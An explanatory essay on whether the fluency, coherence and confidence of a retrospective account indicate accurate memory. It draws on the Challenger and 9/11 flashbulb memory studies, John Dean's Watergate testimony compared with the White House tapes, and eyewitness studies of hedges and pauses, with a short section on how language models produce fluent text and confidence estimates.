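# Does a fluent account mean an accurate memory? Testimony, confabulation and AI-generated reports

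## How ease and coherence could indicate accuracy

A retrospective account is a report, given afterwards, of what happened, what the speaker did or why they did it. Witnesses give such accounts to courts, patients to doctors, and everyone to friends. Listeners usually have no recording to check an account against, so they judge it by whether the speaker tells it easily, whether its parts fit together and whether the speaker seems sure. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied how far listeners can trust these impressions, and researchers now ask the same about AI-generated text.

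In the autumn of 1988, a final-year student at Emory University described how she had heard, almost three years earlier, that the space shuttle Challenger had exploded. She wrote that she was watching television with her roommate in her dormitory room when a news flash came on. Shocked, she went upstairs to talk to a friend and then called her parents. She rated her confidence 5 out of 5 for where she had been, what she was doing, who was with her, how she heard and how she felt. *Phantom flashbulbs* (Winograd and Neisser, 1992) prints this alongside another account from the same student, in which she was in her religion class when some people walked in talking about the explosion, and she watched the television coverage only after class.

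Both answers come from a study by Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch, who had students describe how they heard the news on the morning after the explosion and again two and a half years later. The student's two answers cannot both be right, and the one from the next morning is much more likely to be. She was not unusual. Craik and Jacoby report in *What Are Flashbulb Memories?* that judges scored the agreement between early and late answers at an average of 2.95 out of 7. Eleven of the 40 students scored 0, yet the students were highly confident in their later reports.

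### Truth, reliability and the manner of telling

A case like this raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Is the account true? Is the process that produced it reliable, meaning that it usually produces true accounts? And does the way the account is told provide evidence about either?

Even in ordinary situations, a true account can come from an unreliable process. *A Toaster in the Bathroom* (Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who cannot recall last Wednesday's breakfast and confidently names what he usually eats. His account is true if he did eat his usual breakfast, but he would have said the same if he had eaten something else. Answering from habit works well on ordinary days but fails on the unusual days that courts mostly ask about.

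The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high enough share of true beliefs. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, require only that the process do better than chance. They give the example of German students who had to say whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. Many had heard only of San Diego and chose it for that reason. Because newspapers write more about big cities, this method is more accurate than guessing, although it sometimes gives the wrong city.

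How fluently people speak may not show how well they remember, since someone with a good memory may speak haltingly and someone filling in from habit may not pause at all.

### How memory produces an account

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval. During encoding, a person takes in part of an experience and the brain forms a trace of it. Storage keeps the trace over time, and retrieval brings it back in response to a cue, such as a question. Episodic memory, which is memory of events in one's own past, matters most for testimony. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that toasters belong in kitchens.

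Preservationism is the view that retrieval brings back the content that encoding stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) traces it back to Plato's comparison of memory with a wax tablet. Contemporary psychology leans towards the opposing view, generationism, which holds that a person constructs a more or less adequate picture of the past at the time of recall. Moderate versions of the two views are compatible, because the construction needs stored material.

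Recall involves construction partly because the memory trace is incomplete. *Distinct mechanisms and functions of episodic memory* describes a model in which the brain stores the gist of an episode, a cue selects that trace, and general knowledge can then supply details the person paid no attention to. The brain also stores the features of an event separately and has to recombine them, as *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* explains. Expectation plays a part even before recall, since prior experience can bias what a witness sees, according to *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), the National Research Council's report on eyewitness identification.

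Zoellner and Heinen's group observed this filling-in in an earlier experiment. People explored a virtual environment in which some objects were where they belong and others were not, and then had to recall where each object had been. When they misplaced an out-of-place object, they tended to put it in the room where such things normally go rather than in an unrelated one. This happened more with objects they had merely passed than with objects that mattered to their task. A toaster is more plausible in a kitchen than in a bathroom, so in this case reconstruction made the account more coherent but less accurate.

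Most of what people recall can still be accurate. In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) asked younger and older adults to freely recall real events, which the researchers had controlled and could verify, after days to years. Participants forgot a great deal, but 93% to 95% of the details they reported were accurate, far more than memory scientists and other academics had estimated in a survey. Diamond, in *How accurate is our memory?*, adds that these were fairly clean conditions, without misinformation, leading questions or other events that were easy to confuse with the real ones. Free recall also lets people leave out what they are unsure of, whereas Neisser and Harsch asked their students set questions, which may explain part of the gap between the two results.

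### Fluency, coherence and confidence

Fluency is the ease with which someone produces an account, though in memory research the word usually means how easily an item comes to mind. Listeners experience fluency too. Reber and Unkelbach define processing fluency as the felt ease of taking in a statement, and review evidence that people treat it as a sign of truth. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, participants rated forty statements, then returned to rate another set of forty, half of them repeats. They judged the repeated statements more likely to be true. Later experimenters got similar effects from sharper print and rhyme. The evidence for repetition has held up best; according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, other manipulations such as visual contrast have given mixed results.

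Training can also change people's tendency to trust statements that are easy to read. After Unkelbach trained people on statements in which the easy-to-read ones were always false, they judged hard-to-read statements as more likely to be true. He suggests that people ordinarily trust ease because, in their experience, easy statements have tended to be true.

Coherence is how well the parts of an account fit and support one another. If the parts contradict one another, at least one of them must be false, but a coherent account is not necessarily true. Philosophers have formally studied how much coherence can raise the probability of truth. For years, Neisser remembered hearing of the attack on Pearl Harbor when an announcement interrupted a baseball game on the radio, and then rushing upstairs to tell his mother. This false memory was coherent, but it conflicted with the outside fact that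 nobody broadcasts baseball in December.

Confidence is a person's own estimate of how likely they are to be right. It comes from metacognitive monitoring, the assessment that a person or system makes of its own memory or answer. Monitoring may rely on qualities such as ease of retrieval rather than direct inspection of the memory. Craik and Jacoby think people are so confident in flashbulb memories (memories of hearing shocking news) partly because these memories are vivid, elaborate and easy to retrieve. If so, a juror who is impressed by a smooth account and then by the witness's certainty may be counting one piece of evidence twice.

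Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe two ways to evaluate confidence in both people and machines. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence should be right. Discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

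Confidence can be well calibrated without helping anyone find errors, and the reverse is also possible. A witness who says she is "75% sure" of every statement and gets three quarters of them right is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't show which statements are wrong. Another witness says "99%" about everything he gets right and "90%" about everything he gets wrong. He is badly overconfident about his errors, but anyone who learned this pattern could identify every one.

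### How much a sign should change one's mind

The value of fluency, or of any other sign, depends on how much more often it appears with accurate statements than with inaccurate ones. This is the likelihood ratio. It enters a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before taking the sign into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

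In an invented example, a witness makes many statements, 75% of which are accurate, so the prior odds of accuracy are 3 to 1. She delivers 80% of her accurate statements fluently and 60% of her inaccurate ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33, which raises the odds to 4 to 1. A fluent statement therefore has an 80% chance of being accurate, a small gain over the 75% for a statement whose delivery is unknown. Hesitation is more informative here. It accompanies 20% of her accurate statements and 40% of her inaccurate ones, so it halves the prior odds and lowers the probability of accuracy to 60%.

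Now suppose she goes over her story with a lawyer several times before the trial. She becomes fluent on 95% of her accurate statements and 93% of her inaccurate ones, but her memory hasn't changed. The likelihood ratio has fallen to about 1.02, and the probability that a fluent statement is accurate is now 75.4%. Although she sounds much more polished, her fluency now gives the jury almost no help in judging which statements are accurate.

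These figures are made up, but they illustrate a real mechanism. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* describes an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay in which some participants saw possible answers to general knowledge questions before the test. They later gave those answers faster and more confidently, whether the answers were right or wrong. Ease can also drop without a matching loss of accuracy. *The effects of delay on objective memory and on the subjective experience* reports experiments in which people became less confident over time, probably because retrieval had become harder, although the quality of their memories hardly changed.

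The chance that a fluent statement is true depends as much on how common true statements are as on how strongly fluency is associated with truth. In an example from a reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's article, only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and a third of the true statements are fluent, compared with one in a thousand of the false ones. Fluency is then over 300 times as common among true statements as among false ones, but a fluent statement still has only about a one in four chance of being true.

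Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and they conclude that fluency is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of those statements are true. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because they assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, so fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help people tell them apart. In their worked example, 90% of the statements are true and people accept 60% of the fluent ones, so 58% of the judgments are correct. That figure is above 50% only because most of the statements are true, and someone who accepted every statement would be right 90% of the time.

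They suggest that the real ratio might be higher because there is only one correct height for the pyramid of Cheops and many wrong ones, so people should encounter the correct figure more often. This seems plausible for encyclopedia facts, but it applies much less to a witness, who mostly repeats her own version, including its errors.

### Accounts from language models

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It writes an answer by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), selecting one and adding it to the text. This tends to produce smooth prose whether or not the statements in it are correct. Hedges such as "I think" are produced the same way, so researchers have to measure whether they go with lower accuracy. Steyvers and Peters distinguish between asking a model to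 state its confidence and calculating that confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

### The need for an independent record

To work out a likelihood ratio, researchers have to sort statements into accurate and inaccurate ones without relying on how the statements sound, because otherwise the reasoning would be circular. They therefore depend on events that left a record.

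In *How to Tell If a Particular Memory Is True or False*, Bernstein and Loftus conclude that it may be virtually impossible to judge a single memory reliably without independent corroboration. In one well-known experiment, Loftus and Pickrell told people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, after parents had confirmed that this never happened. Over three interviews, a quarter of the participants came to believe it. True memories contain more sensory detail than false ones on average, but the differences in controlled experiments are relatively small, and comparisons with detailed false memories of whole events found few differences.

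Records differ in quality, too. The questionnaires from the morning after the Challenger explosion are still the students' own reports, and a student could have made a mistake overnight, whereas a tape recording or a film does not depend on anyone's memory.

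## John Dean's Watergate testimony and the White House tapes

On 17 June 1972, police arrested five men in the offices of the Democratic National Committee in Washington's Watergate building. The men had planned to tap the committee's telephones as part of an illegal operation to help re-elect President Richard Nixon. Senior White House officials spent the following months hiding their connection to the burglary and paid some of the arrested men to keep quiet. John Dean, the president's counsel, had the job of containing the investigation. In June 1973 he described the cover-up to the Senate committee investigating the affair.

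Dean opened his testimony with a 245-page statement about dozens of meetings over several years, some with Nixon. Senator Daniel Inouye found so much detail remarkable from a man who had kept no notes or diary, and asked how Dean had prepared the statement. Dean replied that he had kept a file of newspaper clippings since about the day of the break-in. He had gone through every article in order and worked out what he had been doing at each point, which helped because the White House was so often responding to the press. He said he could recall the gist of a conversation, though not necessarily the words, and that people tend to remember what a president says to them.

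Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compares this with the method of loci, an ancient technique in which a person imagines walking through familiar places to recall items stored there. Dean used moments in time instead of places. He could use the clippings to date public events and remind himself what he was probably doing that week, but he had only memory and inference to reconstruct what Nixon had said in private meetings.

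Some writers called Dean "the human tape recorder". Soon after questioning him, the committee discovered that Nixon routinely and secretly recorded his conversations in the Oval Office. After a legal struggle, Nixon released transcripts of some of the tapes in 1974, with a foreword insisting that they discredited Dean. Dean thought they would prove he had told the truth. Neisser treated the testimony and the transcripts as if they were data from a memory experiment. He analysed the only two conversations in Dean's testimony for which a seemingly unedited transcript had been published.

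### The meeting of 15 September 1972

On 15 September a grand jury indicted the five burglars and two minor figures, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, but nobody more senior. Dean felt he had succeeded, and he expected praise when Nixon called him to the Oval Office that afternoon. Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, was there too, and the meeting lasted 50 minutes. Nine months later Dean described the meeting in about two pages of his statement.

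| Dean's testimony | The transcript |
|---|---|
| Nixon asked him to sit down. | There is no such request, though Nixon may have gestured. |
| Nixon said Haldeman had kept him posted on Dean's handling of the case. | There is no such remark. |
| Nixon began by telling Dean he had done a good job on a difficult task. | There is no clear praise at the start. Much later, Nixon called Dean's handling of the matter skilful. |
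| Nixon was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. | Haldeman and Dean discussed the indictments, but Nixon said nothing of the kind. |
| Dean said he could not take the credit. | There is no such reply. |
| Dean warned that the matter might one day unravel. | Dean predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down". |
| Nixon said that J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, had told him of the bugging of his 1968 campaign. | Nixon brought up the bugging, but it was Dean who brought up Hoover. |

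Neisser concludes that hardly a word of Dean's account of the opening of the meeting was true. Dean did no better on the gist, since his account and the transcript have almost no ideas in common. Some of the errors have simple explanations. For example, Dean may have recalled being asked to sit down because hosts usually ask visitors to. Most of the others flatter him. In his version, Nixon praises him straight away and Dean sees trouble coming. Neisser thinks Dean was describing the meeting as he felt it should have gone.

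When Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words, Dean at first qualified his account. He could not recall Nixon saying that no one in the White House had been indicted, and he admitted that he had only inferred from Nixon's compliments to him that Nixon was pleased about Liddy. Those compliments were largely Dean's own invention, even though he seemed to be carefully separating memory from inference. When Baker kept asking, Dean agreed that one of them was close to Nixon's exact language. He also insisted repeatedly that he had used the word "contained" with Nixon, but the word does not appear in the transcript.

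Baker's questions exposed some of the weakness in Dean's memory for wording, but Neisser suspects that they made Dean more credible overall, because he came across as someone who remembered the gist well and the occasional word exactly. Dean's answers also matched the statement he had given a few days earlier, which might have reassured the senators. But he introduced one answer with "As I tried to describe in my statement", which Neisser takes as a sign that he was remembering the statement and not the meeting, in which case the match was not additional evidence that his account was accurate.

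### The meeting of 21 March 1973

By the following March the defendants were demanding more money and the investigators were getting closer. Dean asked to see Nixon privately so he could lay out all the facts. They talked alone for about an hour, and then Haldeman joined them for about 45 more minutes.

Dean's testimony about the first hour was quite accurate. He had done most of the talking, spending about 20 minutes on events before the break-in and 40 on the cover-up, while Nixon occasionally asked questions or made remarks. Neisser describes Dean as delivering a well-prepared report. Dean had rehearsed it beforehand and kept close to his plan, and he probably went over it again afterwards. His good recall of that hour is therefore weak evidence that he could remember an ordinary conversation, in which he would not have known what was coming.

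The best-known phrase in Dean's testimony grew out of a remark by another White House aide, who had compared the Watergate affair to a growing tumour the day before the meeting. Dean liked the comparison. He told Nixon that there was a cancer "close to the presidency", and he returned to the image twice during the meeting. He quoted himself almost exactly to the senators, but he also told them, incorrectly, that he had warned Nixon that the cancer would kill the president himself if nobody removed it.

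Dean barely mentioned the part of the meeting after Haldeman came in, although Nixon made extraordinary remarks both before and after that point. Nixon said repeatedly that he could find a million dollars to meet the burglars' demands. Dean remembered this but placed it on 13 March, eight days too early, and the transcript for that day contains nothing like it. He also misdated one of his own jokes to 13 March.

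Dean also told the committee that he could "very vividly recall" how Nixon rolled his chair back from his desk, leaned over to Haldeman and said that a million dollars was no problem. A transcript cannot settle whether Nixon moved his chair, but Dean may have had a real memory of it from 21 March. If so, the vivid detail was good evidence that the exchange took place, but not of when it did. The error about the date matters because the committee was trying to establish how far Nixon was involved, which depended partly on when he knew about the payments.

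### What Dean got right

Dean was usually wrong about wording, except for phrases he had used often. He was right about the gist of the first hour on 21 March and wrong about the gist of the opening on 15 September. But he was right that a cover-up was under way at the time of both meetings, that the officials he named took part in it, and that Nixon knew about it and wanted it to succeed.

Neisser coined the term "repisodic" for memories like Dean's, which seem to be of a single episode but really represent a series of repeated events. He thought they did not fit the usual categories. They were not semantic memory (general knowledge), because Dean described particular meetings, and they were not properly episodic, because he was often wrong about what had happened at those meetings. Dean remembered the million-dollar remark because Nixon made it so often, and the cancer phrase because he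 had planned it and used it several times. Neisser compared Dean with people in a Posner and Keele experiment who saw a series of dot patterns, forgot the individual ones and "remembered" a typical pattern they had never seen.

The idea fits 21 March well but not 15 September, when Dean recalled compliments that Nixon had not made. Neisser thinks Dean's ambition and self-regard reshaped his memories in those cases. Together, repetition and wishful thinking can explain almost any mixture of right and wrong answers once the answers are known. But neither explains why Dean's testimony left out Nixon's eventual praise for "putting your fingers in the leaks", which was a striking phrase and just what Dean had hoped to hear.

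Neisser believes that Dean was trying to tell the truth, partly because the real conversation on 15 September was as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean described, so Dean had no need to lie about Nixon. But this argument doesn't apply to what Dean said about himself, because the warning he claimed to have given made him look better than the confident prediction he really made. Neisser allows that Dean may have misreported this deliberately, in which case it isn't evidence of how memory goes wrong.

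Neisser's judgement that Dean was fundamentally right is also based partly on the later trials, in which the most senior members of the White House staff went to prison for doing what Dean had said they did. He argues that if the transcripts had shown Dean to be dishonest or badly mistaken, defence lawyers would have seized on them. But courts can convict people on other evidence, including the tapes themselves, so a guilty verdict does not show that Dean remembered a given conversation. The transcript of 15 September is better evidence that Dean was fundamentally right, because he and Haldeman talk openly about the cover-up in front of Nixon, who never seems surprised.

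Even with that evidence, we can infer little about Dean's memory for conversations from the fact that he was right about the cover-up. He had worked on it for months and would have known about it even if he had forgotten every meeting with Nixon. A listener would have been wrong to trust his account of who said what just because he was truthful about the conspiracy.

Neisser's study was also limited to one man's memory of two conversations, with nobody to compare him with. Neisser guessed that Dean reconstructed more than most people would, because of his character and the high stakes. That may be unfair to Dean. In an experiment by Ross and Sicoly (1979), people tried to recall a conversation three or four days later. They recalled 6% of their own statements and 3% of their partner's, and only 56% of the statements they attributed to their partner were accurate. Dean testified nine months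 after one conversation and three months after the other.

Later psychologists have tended to accept Neisser's interpretation of the case without repeating his comparison of the testimony with the tapes. Belli, Schuman and Jackson (1997), in *Autobiographical Misremembering*, start with Dean but study how ordinary Americans remember public events. They found, for instance, that some people remembered Joe McCarthy, the anti-communist senator, as a man accused of being a communist. Harsch (2010), in *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales*, uses Dean as an example of someone who got details and sequences wrong but described the main characters' intentions truthfully.

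### The Challenger questionnaires

In Neisser and Harsch's Challenger study, unlike in the Dean case, many people answered the same questions. Harsch reports that 106 students filled in the first questionnaire about 23 hours after the accident. About 32 months later, 44 of them answered a second one, and 40 of these came for an interview about six months after that. Only 11 of the 44 remembered having filled in the first questionnaire.

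Students could score up to seven points on the researchers' scale: two each for where they were, what they were doing and how they heard the news, and one for the time of day and the people present. The scoring was lenient, and a student who named the wrong friend as their source could still get one of the two points. Even so, only three of the 44 students scored full marks, and 15 scored 0 or 1. The group's average confidence was 4.17 out of 5.

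At the interview, the correlation between the students' confidence and accuracy was 0.29, which was not statistically significant. With 40 students, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to about 0.55, so it does not establish the common claim that confidence and accuracy were unrelated.

Students who could picture the scene more vividly were more confident, although vividness had no detectable relation to accuracy. Students were also more confident if their second and third accounts agreed. By then they had mostly settled on a story, and 32 of the 40 got exactly the same accuracy score at the interview as they had six months earlier. A friend who heard the same story twice would probably have believed it, but the repetition showed only that the story had become stable.

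Harsch also went back to the accounts and had them rated for coherence. The students had told coherent stories on all three occasions, whatever had happened to their memories of the day.

To bring back the original memories, the interviewer asked students to recall the surroundings and their mood, go through the events in reverse order and imagine how else they might have heard the news. She then showed them what they had written on the morning after the explosion. None of the students whose accounts were wrong said they now remembered the original one, and most preferred their current version. One student doubted his own handwritten statement that his roommate had told him the news, because the roommate was hardly ever there that semester. Another suggested that he must have filled in the first form in a hurry.

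The day after the accident, 21% of the students said they had learned of it from television, but two and a half years later 45% did. Neisser and Harsch suggested that many of them remembered actually watching the coverage but mistook that for the first time they heard the news. Dean seems to have made a similar mistake with the million-dollar remark, which Nixon did make, but on another day.

### Memories of 11 September 2001

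Researchers in several American cities began a larger study after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) reports on 202 people who completed surveys in the second week after the attacks and again at 11, 35 and 119 months. Six of the questions asked how people had learned of the attacks, including where they were, what they were doing and how they felt. Nobody had recorded these moments, so the researchers could measure only consistency, meaning whether later answers matched the first ones.

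After 11 months, 63% of the answers were consistent with the first survey. That fell another seven percentage points over the next two years, then levelled off, and was about 60% after ten years. Average confidence stayed above 4 out of 5 throughout. At ten years, the correlation between confidence and consistency was 0.07 among the 92 people whose survey asked about confidence. One likely reason it was so low is that nearly everyone was sure, with 87% averaging at least 4 out of 5, and confidence is little help in telling good witnesses from bad when almost all of them are confident.

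People who had been living in New York were more confident after ten years than people from elsewhere, but no more consistent. Hirst and colleagues suggest that New Yorkers felt they ought to remember the day and so gave their memories higher confidence ratings. If so, their confidence was partly a judgement about what someone in their position should know.

These results are less dramatic than those from the Challenger study. In *Consistency of flashbulb memories of September 11 over long delays*, Kvavilashvili, Mirani and colleagues (2009) followed 124 adults for two or three years and scored their memories on Neisser and Harsch's seven-point scale. Working from the paper's graph, Hirst's group estimates that people still scored about 5 after three years. The Challenger students averaged 2.95 after a slightly shorter delay. Their memories may have been unusually poor, so that study is not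 a reliable guide to how wrong people normally are when they remember hearing shocking news.

None of these studies shows whether memories of shocking news are worse than other memories, because none of them tested other memories. Talarico and Rubin made that comparison in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (2003). On 12 September 2001 they had 54 Duke University students record how they had heard about the attacks and describe a recent everyday event. They tested the students again 1, 6 or 32 weeks later. Both memories became less consistent over time, to a similar degree. But students' ratings of vividness and their belief in their own accuracy fell only for the everyday event, although forgetting gave them reason to doubt both memories.

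The ten-year study also tracked individual errors. People who gave an inconsistent answer at 11 months were more likely to repeat it at 35 months than to return to their original answer, and those who repeated it usually did so again after ten years. One participant wrote in the first survey that she had been making breakfast in the kitchen. Eleven months later she wrote that she had been folding laundry in her dorm room, and in the last two surveys that she had been ironing there.

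By contrast, people who got facts about the attacks wrong, such as the number of planes or the crash sites, usually corrected themselves by the next survey. Many had forgotten where President Bush had been that morning, but their answers improved sharply after a widely discussed film, *Fahrenheit 9/11*, showed him in a classroom as he heard the news. Hirst and colleagues think that news coverage and conversation correct people's memories of public facts, whereas hardly anyone can correct another person's memory of where they were. Dean was in a similar position in June 1973. He could check his memory of the scandal's public events against his clippings, but he had nothing to check his memory of private conversations with Nixon against until the tapes came out.

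## Hesitation and error in interviews about a staged crime

Psychologists who show people a film of a crime can check almost everything those people later say about it. By contrast, Neisser could check only two of Dean's conversations, and there was no film of the Challenger students hearing the news. A group at Stockholm University has used filmed crimes to test whether witnesses hesitate more when they are wrong, and found that they do. This is the best evidence that listeners have some reason to trust a fluent account.

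Lindholm, Jönsson and Liuzza (2018), in *Retrieval Effort Cues Predict Eyewitness Accuracy*, describe two studies in which people watched a simulated crime and then answered questions about it. The researchers counted effort cues, which are signs that someone is finding it hard to recall something, such as a long pause or an "I think". The witnesses were all trying to be honest, so their errors were mistakes, not lies. Incorrect statements contained more effort cues than correct ones. Witnesses were also more confident when they were right, but confidence did not further help predict which statements were correct once the researchers had accounted for effort cues.

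### The film, the interview and the coding

Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019), in *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, repeated the procedure with 22 psychology students. Each student watched a one-minute film in which a man waits at a bus stop until another man walks up, stabs him in the stomach and leaves. An interviewer then asked the student to recount the events and followed up with open questions, such as how the victim was dressed. The interviewer noted the answers and read them back at the end for the student to rate their confidence in each one from 0 to 100%, so the ratings did not interrupt the student's recall.

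Coders worked from word-for-word transcripts that kept every "uhm". They picked out the statements that the film could confirm or refute, so "He wore sneakers" counted but "He was cold" did not. They marked each statement correct or incorrect and threw out any that were partly right, such as "he was wearing a white jacket" when his jacket was another color. Excluding these statements makes the comparison cleaner than it would be in court, where a witness can easily get a detail partly right. Two other coders counted the effort cues.

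*Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* (2022), a larger study by Gustafsson, Lindholm and three others, used a film in which two people assault a third. Its 56 participants were Swedish speakers with an average age of 29. The coders also looked for false starts and drawn-out words, two cues taken from research on how people speak.

| Cue | What coders counted | 22 witnesses (2019) | 56 witnesses (2022) |
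|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | A pause of over two seconds, before or during an answer | More in incorrect statements | More in incorrect statements |
| Hedge | "I think", "maybe", "sort of" | More in incorrect statements | More in incorrect statements |
| Word filler | "well", "you know", "Let's see" | More in incorrect statements | More in incorrect statements |
| Non-word filler | "uh", "hm", sighs | No clear difference | More in correct statements |
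| Response time | Seconds before the answer began | Longer for incorrect statements | Not measured |
| False start | "He wher-, he wore a hat" | Not counted | No clear difference |
| Prolongation | A drawn-out word | Not counted | No clear difference |

In both studies, delays and hedges were still associated with errors when the researchers considered all the main cues together, but word fillers no longer were. In the 2019 study, delays were a better predictor of errors than the exact time a witness took to start answering, probably because people often keep searching their memory after they start to speak.

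Results for fillers like "uh", which most people associate with uncertainty, differed across three papers. Fillers were more common in incorrect statements in the 2018 paper, showed no clear pattern in the 2019 paper and were more common in correct statements in the 2022 paper. Jurors therefore have no good reason to distrust a witness for saying "uh". One explanation for the mixed results is that speakers use "uh" much like an ordinary word, largely to manage whose turn it is to talk, as the psycholinguists Clark and Fox Tree argue. A witness who says "uh" may know the answer and be deciding how to phrase it.

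### How much a hedge tells a listener

The witnesses in the 2022 study gave confidence ratings for 5,918 statements, of which 4,397 were correct. The researchers combined long pauses and hedges into an effort index, which averaged 0.42 for correct statements and 0.77 for incorrect ones. They had planned to include every cue that helped to predict accuracy, but dropped "uh" because it predicted correct statements rather than incorrect ones. Earlier findings gave them a good reason to drop it, but they still settled on the index after seeing the results.

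Psychologists often measure a difference like this with *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. For the effort index, *d* was 0.44. Witnesses' confidence distinguished correct from incorrect statements better, with a *d* of 0.70. It averaged 86% for correct statements and 72% for incorrect ones. If the scores followed bell curves, effort would score about 0.62 and confidence about 0.69 on the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is chance. Counts of hedges do not follow a bell curve, so the figure for effort is only approximate, but neither measure comes close to reliably separating correct statements from incorrect ones.

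The researchers also estimated how much each additional hedge changes the odds that a statement is correct when confidence and the other cues stay the same. They found an odds ratio of 0.71, which means that one more hedge multiplies the odds by 0.71. The effect on an average statement is a matter of arithmetic:

- 4,397 of 5,918 statements were correct, or about 74%, which gives odds of 2.89 to 1.
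- One more hedge lowers the odds to 2.89 × 0.71 = 2.05 to 1, or about 67%.
- One more long pause, with an odds ratio of 0.84, lowers them to 2.43 to 1, or about 71%.

*Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* describes the first odds ratio as a likelihood when it reports that a statement without a hedge is "29% more likely to be correct" than a statement with one. The odds of being correct are 29% lower for a hedged statement, but the probability is only about 7 percentage points lower. A reader who took 29% off the probability would wrongly think that a hedged statement had a 53% chance of being correct.

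Hedged statements are still right 67% of the time, so a listener who rejected them all would throw out about two true statements for every false one. A hedge is somewhat more useful to listeners who don't know how confident the witness is, because the figure of 0.71 excludes what the hedge reveals about confidence. Even for them, it is a good reason to look for other evidence about the detail but not to disbelieve it.

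The researchers suggest that police could start by treating statements without hedges or delays as correct, an approach that has had some success in helping people judge testimony. They advise caution, because some people hesitate much more than others. A listener learns less from an "I think" when the speaker says it in every sentence than when the speaker rarely says it.

### Why ease goes with accuracy

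The psychologist Asher Koriat argues that people can't directly sense how strong a memory is. In *Illusions of Knowing*, Koriat (1998) considers the feeling of knowing, which is the sense that one knows something one can't currently recall. He thinks this feeling depends on how much partial information comes to mind, and how easily. For example, someone who can't recall an actor's name but thinks of a first letter and the title of a film may feel sure that they know the name. Their confidence comes from what they thought of while searching, since they can't inspect the name itself.

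The feeling can therefore be only as accurate as the information it is based on. To test this, Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, sorted general knowledge questions by how readily they bring answers to mind and how often those answers are right. For most questions, whatever comes to mind is at least partly right, so the feeling is a good guide. The feeling is misleading when a question readily brings a wrong answer to mind. Many people who try to name the capital of Australia think of Sydney at once, and on Koriat's theory they should feel that they know the answer.

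Koriat later extended this idea into cue-utilization theory, which covers the other judgements people make about their own memories, including confidence. In this theory, some judgements come automatically from the experience of remembering, so a memory that comes to mind quickly feels strong. People can also base judgements on their beliefs about memory, as when a witness lowers her confidence about the colour of a coat because she saw it at night.

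The film studies give this theory some support. If people base their confidence on how hard they find it to remember, then much of the link between confidence and accuracy should disappear once researchers account for effort. All of the link disappeared in the 2018 research, 57% in the 2019 research, and 23% in the largest study. Perhaps witnesses relied on other cues as well, or perhaps pauses and hedges capture only part of how hard remembering feels.

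Hedges are also a problem as evidence for the theory because people ordinarily say "I think" to show that they are unsure. A witness's low confidence may therefore cause her hedging rather than result from it. The film studies cannot settle this because the researchers only observed how much effort people showed. Testing whether ease causes confidence requires changing how easily an answer comes.

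### Making wrong answers come easily

In 1993, Kelley and Lindsay showed people possible answers before a general knowledge test. Some were correct, some wrong but related to the question, and some wrong and unrelated, yet participants later gave even the wrong ones faster and with more confidence. The experimenters had chosen which answers would come easily, so the ease of a wrong answer did not reflect what the participant had known beforehand. Participants still seem to have taken it as a sign of knowledge.

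This result fits with the film studies. The Stockholm witnesses had only the film to draw on, with no newspaper report, leading question or other witness's version, so when a detail came easily, the most likely reason was that they had seen it. For Kelley and Lindsay's participants, an answer could also come easily for a second reason, which was as likely to produce a wrong answer as a right one. To judge how well a witness's fluency indicates accuracy, a listener therefore needs to know what else the witness has read or heard about the event.

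Chandler (1994) found that people who had studied pictures related to the ones in a memory test could become less accurate but more confident. She concluded that confidence does not depend only on the strength of a memory.

Other researchers have tried to make remembering feel easy or hard by varying how much people have to recall. The method comes from a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who had people think of either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who were asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had struggled to think of so many. By the same logic, a witness who struggles to list many reasons for picking someone out of a lineup should become less sure of her choice.

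Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, found no such effect. In their first study, 343 participants gave different numbers of reasons for an identification. In two more studies, 350 and 312 participants gave different numbers of examples of a strong or weak memory. Neither task affected confidence or related judgements, such as how good participants thought their view had been. The researchers also repeated Schwarz's original experiment with 661 people and could not reproduce his result. In three of the four studies, participants did find the longer task harder, so the method usually worked as intended, but they didn't treat the difficulty as a reason for doubt.

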